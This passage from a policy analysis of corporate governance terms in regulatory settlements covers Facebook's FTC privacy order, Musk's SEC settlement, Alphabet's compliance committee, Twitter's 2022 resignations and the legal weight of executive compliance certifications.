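An order could close the gap by treating a failure to renominate a committee member as a removal, or by giving members fixed terms of several years. Neither change would stop a majority shareholder from voting for someone else when a term ended. To prevent that, the regulator would need Zuckerberg to personally sign a promise about his shares, for instance to vote them on committee members in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

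### Tesla: terms that bound the chief executive personally

In September 2018, a year before the Facebook settlement, the SEC charged Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, with fraud over his tweets about taking the company private. It settled with both Musk and Tesla within days, so the terms could bind him personally as well as the company. Fortune's *Tesla’s SEC Deal May Finally Throttle Elon Musk’s Dominance—and Conflicts* (2018) suggested that the deal might bring reforms that governance experts had wanted at Tesla for years.

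The settlement announced by the SEC required Musk to give up the chair of Tesla's board for three years. Tesla had to appoint two new independent directors and create a committee of independent directors, and Musk and the company each paid $20 million. The court document, quoted by NYU Law, gave Tesla 90 days to comply. It also required an experienced securities lawyer, procedures to oversee all of Musk's communications about the company, and written certification of compliance. Besides Musk's tweets, the committee was to review conflicts of interest and personnel issues involving senior managers, according to the law firm Weil.

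The separate chair is the easiest of these terms to enforce, because anyone can check who holds the post. Robyn Denholm became chair in November 2018 and still held the post when Musk's three-year bar expired. But Musk remained chief executive, and a chair mainly controls the agenda and the running of meetings. A company can comply with the term and change little if the new chair never schedules a discussion that the chief executive would rather avoid.

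A settlement can add directors who owe the chief executive nothing. That mattered at Tesla, where Quartz's *Tesla’s settlement with the SEC means a lot more supervision* described a board stacked with Musk's allies. But the two new directors could not outvote the rest, and Tesla chose them itself. *Tesla names independent board members in SEC settlement* (2018) reported that the company picked Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, a Walgreens executive, and Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle. Ellison had publicly called himself a close friend of Musk's that October. A regulator can reduce the risk that a company chooses the chief executive's allies by reserving the right to object to candidates before they are appointed.

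The control on Musk's communications came closest to a power to halt, because someone else had to approve a message before it could go out. As quoted by GeekWire, it covered written messages that "contain, or reasonably could contain" information material to Tesla or its shareholders. In practice, Musk first judged what might be material, so a message he considered harmless never reached a reviewer.

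On 4 October, a week after agreeing to the terms, Musk mocked the SEC on Twitter as the "Shortseller Enrichment Commission", according to Good Morning America. In February 2019 he tweeted a production forecast without approval, and the SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt. The agency said he had not submitted any tweets about Tesla for approval since the policy began. The two sides settled that April by replacing the general test with a list of topics, such as finances and production numbers, that always needed a lawyer's approval.

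The list was a clear improvement, because another person can check whether a tweet mentions production numbers. The number of submissions is also a useful warning sign, since a chief executive who constantly tweets about the company but never asks for approval is almost certainly not following the procedure. A safety team would have the same problem if it could review only models its chief executive already considered dangerous.

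### Alphabet: a committee won by shareholders

Shareholders can also obtain governance terms. In December 2021 two pension funds brought a derivative suit, suing directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent, on the company's behalf. The funds alleged that these leaders had exposed Alphabet to antitrust cases. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), filed by the funds' law firm, Scott+Scott, the claims also targeted Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt as controlling shareholders.

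According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action*, Alphabet agreed to create a Risk and Compliance Committee of the board, keep a council of managers to support it, and spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the board's audit and compliance committee had overseen these matters before the settlement.

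The funds' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, told the court in July 2025 that he had wanted a separate committee because an audit committee naturally worries most about the accounts (*Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). He also said that board minutes recorded warnings about Google's contracts but nothing changed, and that other problems never reached the board. He had spent a year and a half negotiating for the committee, and Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, agreed that they had fought over it more than over the money.

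Both lawyers presented the committee as a first for a large technology company, and Coughlin cited Meta as a company without one. But Meta had run a separate privacy and product compliance committee until the month before, when it merged that work with audit. A joint committee can connect compliance problems with financial ones, but it may neglect privacy when the accounts are due. Comparing the time each subject gets on the agenda would be one way to check whether this happens.

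Judge Rita Lin raised a harder objection in *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025). The complaint alleged that the board had received warnings and ignored them because insiders controlled it, so she asked how a better channel for warnings would help. In *Plaintiffs' Response to June 18, 2025 Court Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Scott+Scott replied that direct and regular oversight would help the board engage with future warnings. This hardly answers her question, since the reply mentions nothing that would make committee members harder for insiders to replace. Lin still saw value in the committee and remarked that it was hard to imagine a reform that would tackle insider control directly, though the rule in Facebook's charter at least attempts to do so.

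The spending commitment was worth much less than it sounded because, as Lin noticed, the $500 million was a total, not an addition to what Alphabet already spent. Feldman could not say what the company spent on compliance overall, but he said one programme to centralize it cost $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. The settlement requires an average of $50 million a year over ten years, less than that programme alone cost in 2024. Lin compared it to promising her son an allowance of at least $15 when he had been getting $20 for years. By the end of the hearing, Feldman accepted her view that Alphabet would probably have spent far more than $500 million anyway.

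A minimum can still be useful, because it protects a compliance budget from later cuts and an accountant can check it. But an enforcer should ask for several years of past spending figures before agreeing on a number, and define which costs count. The same goes for structural reforms a company has already made. Feldman warned that if courts give no credit for changes adopted during a lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers in the next case will ask the company to delay its reforms until it settles. One answer is to give credit for a promise to keep an existing reform, but less than for a new reform.

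Lin approved the settlement in September 2025 and awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they had sought, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reported that her court will keep jurisdiction over enforcement. The best evidence on the new committee will probably be its minutes. If they list warnings but record no decisions, Alphabet will have recreated the problem Coughlin described with a different group of directors.

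## Compliance officers with protected positions

Facebook's privacy committee might meet only four times a year, so employees do the daily work of the privacy programme. Part VII.C of the Facebook order puts designated compliance officers in charge of the programme. Facebook chooses them, but the Independent Privacy Committee must approve them, and one must be the company's Chief Privacy Officer for Product. Removing an officer takes a majority of the committee, so two directors on a committee of three can keep an officer in place against the chief executive's wishes.

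The committee has less power here than it might seem. The clause gives it only "reasonable approval", so Facebook could object if the committee turned down a qualified candidate because it preferred someone else. The FTC (2019) announced that only the committee could remove an officer, but under the order Facebook removes officers with the committee's consent. The committee therefore probably could not remove an officer whom managers liked because he never raised problems. A short addition letting the committee remove an officer on its own initiative would fix this.

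### What the protection leaves exposed

A chief executive who cannot dismiss an officer can still make the job impossible. Part VII.C does not cover the officer's pay, budget, staff or reporting line. Suppose an officer has 200 staff and the head of product sets the officer's bonus. Facebook could cut the staff to 20 and the bonus to nothing without asking the committee, and the officer would keep the title. If the officer then resigned, the removal clause would probably not apply, because Facebook had not formally removed the officer. The FTC could argue that Facebook had forced the officer out, but the order doesn't define removal.

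Facebook's safeguards have to match the volume and sensitivity of the data at risk. This partly protects the programme's budget, because a severe enough cut would eventually put the whole programme in breach. But the FTC would have to prove that the safeguards had failed, which is much harder than proving that the budget had been cut.

The post of Chief Privacy Officer for Product also has a built-in conflict. Protti, who held it when the order took effect, described his task as helping to change how the whole company approached privacy. Working closely with the product teams helps because someone who sits with the engineers hears about a feature while it is still easy to change. The conflict arises if the officer's pay or promotion depends on products launching on time, which the order does not forbid. A drafter could easily keep the early access and remove most of the conflict by barring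 any bonus tied to launches, growth or revenue.

### One product through the privacy review

Suppose Facebook wants to let teenagers share their live location with friends. Under Part VII.E.2 of the order entered by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the company must carry out a privacy review before launching the feature. The reviewers assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards against those risks, and whether the feature gives users enough notice and, where necessary, asks for their consent.

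Because the feature is for minors, it counts as a material risk, so Facebook must also write a Privacy Review Statement. This describes what data the feature collects, how the company will use and share it, what users will be told, what could go wrong and which safeguards would help. It must also list any other safeguards Facebook knew about but did not adopt, with the reason for each. If the team had considered showing only a teenager's neighbourhood but dropped the idea because testers used the feature less, Facebook would have to record that in the statement.

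This last item is probably the most useful part of the process. If a stalker later used the feature to find a child, the FTC could ask for the statement and learn that Facebook had known of a safer design. Employees who expect a regulator to read their reasons may choose more carefully. They may also avoid thinking of alternatives, since the duty covers only "known" safeguards.

Facebook then records the review's "decision or recommendation", which may be approval, conditional approval or rejection. The compliance officers' quarterly report to the chief executive and the assessor contains the statements, a summary of them and a list of all the privacy decisions. The assessor must get the statements and the list at least 21 days before the committee's quarterly meeting, and the summary at least 14 days before. The FTC can have a copy if it asks.

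The order does not name the person who decides, so Facebook could comply by giving the decision to a compliance officer. It could also comply by having the privacy team make a recommendation and leaving the decision to the feature's manager or to Mark Zuckerberg. The clause does not clearly require a human to decide, which became important when Meta later automated some of its reviews.

Read literally, the wording may even allow Facebook to launch a product that its own reviewers rejected, as long as it records the rejection. The company must describe each reviewed product that it "ultimately implemented" and record the result of the review, which can be a rejection. The FTC would presumably argue that a programme whose rejections could be ignored did not protect anyone's privacy. Naming the compliance officers as the people who decide would have been simpler.

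### Twitter's order named a decision-maker but did not protect the officers

Twitter's history with the FTC resembles Facebook's. It accepted an order in 2011 after hackers got into its systems, and in 2022 it paid $150 million to settle claims that it had broken that order by targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses collected for account security. The settlement came with a new twenty-year order. Twitter became X Corp. after Elon Musk bought it, and X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) reproduces the new order.

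The 2022 order also requires a privacy review before Twitter launches a risky product, and a written report with fourteen required elements. It goes further than the Facebook order by requiring Twitter to put a senior officer, or a senior team of at most five people, in charge of any decision to collect, use or share the data the order covers. But Twitter could choose and dismiss those people, and the employees who ran the programme, as it liked.

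| | Facebook order | Twitter order |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the compliance officers | Privacy committee | Nobody outside management |
| Whose consent the company needs to remove one | A majority of the committee | Nobody's |
| Who decides how the company uses data | Not specified | A senior officer or a team of up to five |
| Who receives the written programme | Chief executive and committee, yearly | The board or, if there is none, a senior officer, quarterly |
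| Whether the company must report an officer's departure | No | No |

### The resignations of November 2022

Musk took over on 27 October 2022, and Twitter had until 22 November to put the new programme in place. Its chief information security officer, Lea Kissner, and its chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, resigned on 9 November, and its chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, followed the next day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), these three were the only remaining members of the Data Governance Committee, which adapted the company's data policies to the order. The post of general counsel had been empty since the takeover. Half of the company's employees left within weeks, according to the same filing.

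Some of the privacy and security staff who left were worried that the company would ask them to break the order, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2023). A rule against dismissing them would not have helped much, because they could have kept their jobs and still been unable to do them properly.

Kissner, a former executive, later testified that product launch reviews and controls on access to data were "effectively dismantled", Fortune (2023) reported. About half of the controls in the security programme had no designated employee responsible for making them work. Kieran, another former executive, testified that nobody was responsible for about 37% of privacy controls.

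Kissner also testified that Musk had launched Twitter Blue, a paid service that included a verification badge, so fast that it skipped the usual privacy and security review. The company withdrew it within days. The launch may not have broken the new order's review clause, because it came before the deadline of 22 November. A drafter could avoid such a gap by requiring reviews of new products from the first day, even if the rest of the programme takes six months to build.

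Andrew Sayler, the former director of security engineering, described requests from Musk to give outsiders access to Twitter's systems without the normal vetting (Newsday). According to a 2024 FTC account, quoted in a comment by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads and other groups (2026), longtime security employees stepped in when they received instructions that would have broken the order. These employees had no special protection, and the Facebook order would not have given them any, since it covers only the designated officers. It would make sense to protect any employee who refuses an instruction because they reasonably believe it would breach the order.

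Most of this testimony comes from people who had left the company, in passages the government picked. David Roque, a partner at the accounting firm Ernst & Young, is a more convincing witness because he criticized both sides. Twitter had hired his firm as its assessor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) quotes him as saying that the departures "left holes operationally", including among the people who could be responsible for controls. His team had planned to start work on site in January 2023, but the company kept replying that it lacked the staff to help, and finally offered 15 March, which would have left about ten weeks of the assessment period. Ernst & Young resigned in February, partly because it wasn't sure that X would have an executive able to vouch for the programme.

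Roque also testified that the FTC seemed to be trying to influence his findings before he had begun. He thought the agency expected him to report deficiencies, and he found it unusual that its staff gave him a list of procedures to carry out.

The removal clause in Facebook's order would not have applied to the three resignations at Twitter, but the privacy committee might have helped more. Twitter's board dissolved when the company went private, and Musk became the sole director, so the only board member who could receive the quarterly programme documents was the man whose decisions had alarmed the staff. The Facebook order binds the company's "successors and assigns", so a buyer who took Meta private would still need independent directors for the privacy committee. Under similar terms, an officer at Twitter could have taken concerns to a director other than Musk.

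### X's attempts to end the order

In July 2023 X asked the federal court in San Francisco to end what it called a "misfit consent order" and to rein in an investigation "tainted by bias" (Fortune (2023)). The FTC had sent Twitter three demand letters in the five months before the takeover and 17 since. Those 17 letters contained more than 200 separate demands, and the FTC also wanted to question Musk under oath. The government replied that anyone would ask questions when half of a company's staff had gone. It also argued that the judge could not end X's duties because they came from the FTC's order, not the court's.

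Judge Thomas Hixson denied the motion after a hearing in November 2023. He distinguished the court's short order from the attached compliance terms, which he described as an FTC order. The appeals court in Facebook's case interpreted almost identical wording the opposite way, so drafters should not copy it again.

X then took its request to the FTC in a May 2026 petition. It argues that the company that accepted the order no longer exists, that the people responsible for the old failures have left, and that compliance has cost nearly $17 million since 2022. The government had treated those same departures as a warning sign. X also objects to a December 2022 demand in which FTC staff asked it to identify every journalist with access to its internal documents, and named four of them. Whatever the FTC's purpose, its broad power to demand information made that request possible, and a drafter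 could limit the power to matters that bear on compliance with the order.

X's best evidence comes from its new assessor, FTI Consulting, which reported no material noncompliance and found that the company had implemented and maintained the required programme. This suggests that X rebuilt much of what it had lost. But the findings X quotes cover May 2023 to May 2025, so they are not evidence about the months after the resignations. X also relies on a ruling in a private lawsuit, in which a California appeals court held that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the use of contact details for advertising. The ruling does not bind the FTC, and the state's supreme court has agreed to review a separate point in the case.

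The FTC (2026) accepted public comments on the petition until 2 July. Thirteen states led by Iowa support X, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses*. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, finds merit in many of X's arguments and sees no good reason for orders to last twenty years by default. Three senators urged the FTC to refuse the petition in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), warning that if X's argument succeeded, any company could escape oversight by changing its name. Swift (2026), in *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders*, expects other large technology companies to make similar requests if X wins.

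The FTC had not announced a decision by early December 2026. As a fallback, X has asked for the order to end by 31 December. Otherwise it runs until 2042 (California Business and Consumer Services Agency, 2026).

### Drafting for the day an officer leaves

The Facebook order has no rule for a vacancy. If the Chief Privacy Officer for Product resigned, Facebook would arguably be in breach at once, since one of the designated officers must hold that post. But no regulator would sue over a week's gap, and the company could let the search drag on. A better clause would give the company perhaps two working days to name an acting officer and 60 days to propose a permanent one to the committee. If it missed either deadline, it could not launch any product with a material privacy risk until it filled the post.

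That rule could give an officer too much leverage, because a threat to resign would also be a threat to stop launches. The committee can reduce the problem by approving a list of successors in advance. The list should have more than one name, since Twitter lost three senior people in two days.

The regulator should also hear about a departure quickly. Both orders give the company 14 days to report a change in its corporate structure or contact person, but neither requires a report when a compliance officer leaves. The Twitter resignations were public almost immediately, and X's lawyers confirmed the dates to the FTC in a letter five weeks later. At a privately owned company, a regulator might not find out for months. The order could require the company to report a departure within three days and give the departing officer a separate right to explain the reasons to the regulator. It should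 forbid any severance agreement that limits what the officer can tell the regulator, because a company could otherwise pay the officer to stay silent.

A guarantee of resources is harder to write. A fixed budget soon goes out of date, and a company may agree to a minimum far below what it already spends, as Alphabet did. The Twitter testimony suggests a better measure. The order could require every control to have a named owner, and the company to tell the committee and the regulator if more than, say, 5% of controls have been without one for 30 days. An assessor could check this from a list of controls and their owners, and on Kissner's and Kieran's figures Twitter would have failed by a wide margin. A company could cheat by giving one employee 300 controls, so the list should show how many each person has. For pay, the simplest protection is to let the committee set the officer's salary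 and bonus.

The officers also need a way to reach the directors who protect them. Unlike the assessor, Facebook's compliance officers have no right to meet the committee without managers present, so they might speak to it only with their own boss in the room. The order could give them that right, and the rights to put an item on the agenda and to call a meeting between the regular ones. These rights don't help if the chief executive is the only director. The order should require at least two independent directors for as long as it lasts, including after a sale, and let the officer go directly to the regulator whenever those seats are empty.

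## Personal certifications by executives

Under Part XI of the order entered by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Facebook's compliance officers and chief executive must sign quarterly and annual certifications of the privacy programme, which the company sends to the FTC. The company breaches the order if an officer refuses to sign, which gives a protected officer some leverage. The signature is also meant to make the chief executive care whether the programme works. Facebook's *FTC Agreement Brings Rigorous New Standards for Protecting Your Privacy* (2019) says the process "stops at the desk of our CEO".

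The quarterly certification covers only Part VII, the privacy programme, while the annual one covers the whole order. Both state that Facebook has complied in all material respects and that it is not aware of any material noncompliance that it has not corrected or disclosed to the FTC.

The duty to certify began a year after the order took effect. The first full quarter after that date was July to September 2021, so nobody at Facebook had to sign until more than two years after the settlement was announced. The company will file about 76 quarterly certifications over the order's life. Each is due within 45 days of the end of the quarter, or by the privacy committee's first meeting about that quarter if that comes sooner. The directors will therefore usually discuss a quarter after the chief executive has certified it, and Part XI doesn't entitle them to a copy of the certification. A drafter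 could send them the draft certification a week before the filing date.

### What the qualifiers allow

The order does not define "in all material respects". Emailing one user's details to the wrong address is surely immaterial, and exposing millions of users' locations for a month is surely material, but most real failures fall between these. Accountants judge materiality partly by comparing an error with a company's profit. There is no settled equivalent for privacy or for the safety of an AI model. An order could specify that some failures always count as material, such as any that affects at least 10,000 users or lasts at least 30 days.

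The phrase "not aware of" refers to Facebook's awareness, not the signer's. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in doing their jobs, so the statement can be false even if the signer is honest. The exception for problems that Facebook has "corrected or disclosed" rewards disclosure, because the company can truthfully make the statement if it has told the FTC about a failure. But the exception also lets Facebook avoid disclosing a failure that it found in July and fixed in September. The other required statement, that Facebook "maintained" a compliant programme during the quarter, might still cover that failure, but the company could argue that one repaired fault was not a material lapse.

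Part XI also gives a closed list of what the signers may rely on. For the quarterly certification, the chief executive "shall rely, and be entitled to rely, solely on" three things:

- his personal knowledge
- sub-certifications, which are internal statements of compliance from the staff who run the programme
- the summaries of that quarter's privacy reviews, and any material issues in reports about developers' misuse of data

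For the annual certification, he also reviews the written privacy programme. The compliance officers have a similar list.

The word "entitled" protects an executive who believed what competent staff told him, which seems fair at a company with tens of thousands of employees. The word "solely" is odd, because it appears to stop him from relying on the assessor's findings or an internal audit. He can't ignore problems he is told about, since anything he reads becomes personal knowledge. But Part XI doesn't require him to look for problems or test the claims in a sub-certification.

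Another gap is that the annual certification covers the whole order but the sub-certifications cover only Part VII. Nobody below the chief executive and the compliance officers has to confirm, for example, that Facebook obeyed Part IV, which bans advertising based on phone numbers that users gave for account security. Adding a few words to the order would extend the sub-certifications to every part.

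Zuckerberg signs only in his official capacity, so the certification is the company's statement. If he stepped down, his successor would have to sign, and Zuckerberg would have no further obligation.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A false certification could lead to civil and criminal penalties, according to Fox Business' *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg required to certify compliance in FTC settlement*. It is hard to find the basis for personal civil penalties in the order, because Part XI places the duty on Facebook and not on the people who sign. The criminal risk is real, however. The federal false statements law applies to anyone, whatever capacity they sign in, and carries up to five years in prison. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that:

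- the certification was false
- the falsehood was material, meaning that it could have influenced the FTC
- the signer knew it was false
- the signer acted wilfully, which prosecutors take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful

The statement also has to concern a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, which nobody would dispute here. It does not have to be under oath, as it would for perjury. Part XI does not require an oath, although Parts XII and XIII require Facebook to swear to several filings that are more routine.

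The case would usually depend on whether the signer knew the statement was false. Prosecutors can sometimes prove deliberate ignorance instead, but they must show that the signer believed the statement was probably false and took active steps to avoid finding out, so an executive who only failed to ask is not guilty. The qualifiers also make knowledge harder to prove, because a defendant can argue that he honestly thought a problem was immaterial or already fixed.

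No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged anyone over a certification under the Facebook order or any similar FTC privacy order. The closest case is probably Joe Sullivan's. In 2016, when Sullivan was Uber's security chief, hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements, and the FTC did not hear of the hack for a year. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation. Prosecutors had evidence of what Sullivan himself knew and did. They would rarely have such evidence against a chief executive who relied on other people's certifications when signing one.

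A court could also hold Facebook in contempt for a false certification, without proof of intent. That option seemed unavailable in November 2023, when Judge Kelly ruled that the FTC's order was not part of the court's decree (described in Meta's complaint, 2023). The appeals court took the opposite view in 2025, so contempt now seems more available.

### One failure missing from a sub-certification

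Suppose that on 10 August the team controlling employees' access to data discovers a fault that for months has let 3,000 employees with no business need open a table of users' locations. Part VII requires Facebook to prevent this. The team's manager expects to fix the fault by the end of the year and doesn't want an argument, so she leaves it out of her sub-certification for July to September. The chief executive and the compliance officers sign in November.

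The certification depended entirely on one manager's honesty, because nothing else on the closed list would have revealed the problem. The privacy reviews cover new and modified products, but this table was old. The incident reports cover misuse by outside developers, and the people involved here were Facebook's own employees.

The chief executive has committed no crime, because he didn't know about the fault. The same goes for the compliance officers, unless someone had told one of them about it.

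The manager faces a greater risk of criminal liability, even though she sent nothing to the FTC. Federal law punishes a person who wilfully causes someone else to make a false statement, even if the person making it doesn't know it is false. A prosecutor would have to show that she knew her form would be used for a certification to the government and that she left out the fault on purpose. If she honestly thought the fault was too minor to mention, she has committed no crime either.

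Facebook itself is liable regardless of intent, because it broke Part VII by leaving the table open. It also sent the FTC a false certification, since what the manager knew probably counts as the company's knowledge. If a court treated the fault as one continuing violation from 10 August to 31 December, the maximum penalty at the 2025 rate would be $53,088 a day for 144 days, or about $7.6 million. The government could instead try to count each affected user as a separate violation.

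If a colleague of the manager's had emailed the chief executive about the fault in September, the chief executive would have had personal knowledge of it, and his signature could be a crime. An executive who understands this has some reason to prefer not to receive such emails. A duty to make reasonable inquiries before signing would reduce that incentive, because he would be accountable for failing to ask. The order could also require each sub-certification to list every known failure, however small, with copies to the assessor and the committee. To hide the fault, the manager would then have to lie instead of deciding that it wasn't material.

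### The release of officers and directors

The certifications cover conduct after the settlement. The settlement also released Facebook's officers and directors from liability for past breaches of the 2012 order, even undiscovered ones. This release was one of the main reasons for the two dissents.

Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that Zuckerberg, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and others had received "blanket immunity", as quoted in Workplace Fairness' *FTC strikes $5B Facebook settlement against fierce Democratic objections*. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg. The dissenters also argued that the FTC's investigation did not justify such a broad release. A lawyer quoted in an article hosted by the law firm Hunton was not sure she had ever seen a settlement give immunity for unidentified misconduct. She guessed that the FTC expected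 the new privacy programme to deal with any such misconduct.

The majority replied mainly by pointing to what the agency could realistically win. According to Next TV's *FTC's Simons*, the FTC had not deposed Zuckerberg, but it indicated that the settlement achieved more than pursuing him would have. Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, emphasized that the order would protect users immediately and put "privacy guardrails at every level of the company". A lawsuit would have taken years, and the agency might have lost.

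That is a fair argument for settling with Facebook, but a weaker one for releasing people the FTC had not questioned. Case law lets the agency pursue an executive who took part in a company's deception or had the authority to control it, and Zuckerberg plainly had that authority. The FTC was also willing to name individuals in the same affair, since it announced an action against Alexander Nix, the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, on the same day as the settlement. The majority could still say that Facebook would never have signed without the release, and later testimony suggests this was true.

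### Whether Facebook paid extra to protect Zuckerberg

Shareholders first sued Facebook's leaders in Delaware in April 2018, over the data that Cambridge Analytica had obtained. After Facebook settled with the FTC, pension funds and other investors added a claim that the directors had overpaid the agency to shield Zuckerberg. Gizmodo reported that shareholders in one complaint called the deal an "express quid pro quo" to keep him from being named, made personally liable or even questioned under oath. According to the Daily Dot, shareholders alleged in one of the suits that the FTC had sent Facebook's lawyers a complaint in February 2019 naming Zuckerberg as a defendant.

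The shareholders cited a paper by Gibson Dunn, a law firm advising Facebook, that put the maximum penalty at about $104 million, according to ITPro's *Facebook may have overpaid privacy fine by $4.9B*. A Delaware judge also cited the paper when he ordered the company to hand over more documents, according to Hals (2021) in *Judge Questions Why Facebook May Have Overpaid in Data Privacy Settlement*. The judge found nothing in the earlier documents to explain why Facebook would pay more than its apparent maximum penalty.

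The figure is weak evidence of an overpayment, though. A company's own lawyers have good reason to keep the count of violations low, and the government later counted about 900 million, which would have allowed a penalty far above $5 billion. Facebook also bought an end to the investigation and a release for the company itself, so even if it paid a premium, it is hard to say how much of that was for Zuckerberg.

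In 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss the main claims, according to The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023). The plaintiffs obtained more than 1.7 million documents from Meta and the defendants, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025). But in January 2025 Laster sanctioned Sandberg for failing to preserve messages in a personal email account. Missing messages could likewise hinder a prosecutor trying to prove what an executive knew, so an order that relies on certifications should also forbid the signers to discuss compliance on accounts the company doesn't archive.

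At the trial, which began on 16 July 2025, Jeffrey Zients, a Facebook director in 2019, testified that the board had asked its lawyers to tell the FTC that the company would pay billions of dollars but would not accept a settlement that held Zuckerberg personally responsible (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Trial on Privacy Scandal Features Tech, Politics A-List*, 2025). Zients said the directors considered Zuckerberg essential to the business and had seen no sign that he was personally involved in the Cambridge Analytica failures.

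His testimony confirms that protecting Zuckerberg was a condition of the deal. The condition was not necessarily improper, since a board may reasonably want to keep a founder in his job. But Zuckerberg controlled the election of the directors who were deciding what his protection was worth. A regulator could ask for a committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers, to negotiate any release of executives, or it could settle with the executive separately, as the SEC did with Elon Musk.

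The defendants settled on the second morning of the trial, before Zuckerberg had to testify. The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025), and had estimated the company's costs at more than $8 billion, according to Fortune (2025). They accepted $190 million for Meta, less than 3% of the lower figure. The court approved the deal in April 2026, with insurers paying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers received about $58 million of it in fees and expenses, leaving about $132 million for the company, based on figures in Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy*. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether they had overpaid.

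The settlement also contains governance terms, which the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) summarizes:

- Meta must send a board committee summaries of all identified privacy issues every quarter, let employees report concerns anonymously and maintain its ban on retaliation.
- It must adopt a separate code of conduct for directors.
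- Zuckerberg loses his authority to decide whether other directors have conflicts of interest.
- The chief legal officer must approve executives' prearranged share-trading plans before any shares are sold under them.

The quarterly summaries are probably the most useful of these terms for the FTC's order. They could give directors a written account of a problem like the open location table, if someone had identified it and passed it on. Zuckerberg would also learn of such problems if he read the summaries before signing. But the shareholders negotiated these terms and the FTC is not a party to them, so it cannot enforce them as part of its own order.

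### What Sarbanes-Oxley adds, and how well it has worked

The best-known executive certifications come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood. They must also take responsibility for the company's controls, certify that they have evaluated them, and disclose serious weaknesses to the auditors and the board's audit committee. An executive who signs Facebook's certifications has no comparable duty to evaluate controls or disclose weaknesses to the privacy committee.

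Under Section 906, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million if the violation is wilful.

To impose these penalties, prosecutors must still prove that the executive knew the certification was false, which can be difficult. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, the judge in a shareholders' civil suit, which had a lower standard of proof, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

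Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not require proof that an executive knew of misconduct. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay a year's bonuses and profits from share sales. A federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. A similar clause in a privacy order would give an executive a reason to check sub-certifications carefully. At Meta, the clause would have to cover share sales, because Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and no bonus.

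Evidence on whether certification changes behaviour is mixed. In June 2002, shortly before the act, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. If investors had learned something from the oath, share prices should have moved when executives signed or failed to sign. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examined nearly 700 of these companies and found no meaningful reaction. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) did find share-price gains among the 42 banking groups covered, particularly those that outsiders found hard to assess. A signature may therefore be more informative when outsiders can see little for themselves, as with a privacy programme. Both studies measured what investors believed and did not test whether companies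 reported more honestly.

Using data on US companies from 1987 to 2005, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act managers did less to make profits look better through accounting estimates. They did more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending, which are harder to challenge. The study cannot separate the effect of certification from the effects of the act's other reforms or the accounting scandals that preceded it. The finding is still a reason to expect executives to take more liberties with whatever they don't have to certify.

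The most worrying evidence concerns section 404, which requires managers to report on their financial controls. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only about a third had admitted the weaknesses at the time. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found that lawsuits and management turnover were more common at the companies that had admitted the weaknesses than at those that had not. The companies that admitted them may have been in worse trouble to begin with, but an executive who saw the pattern could reasonably conclude that it was safer to say nothing.

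### Allowing an honest "no"

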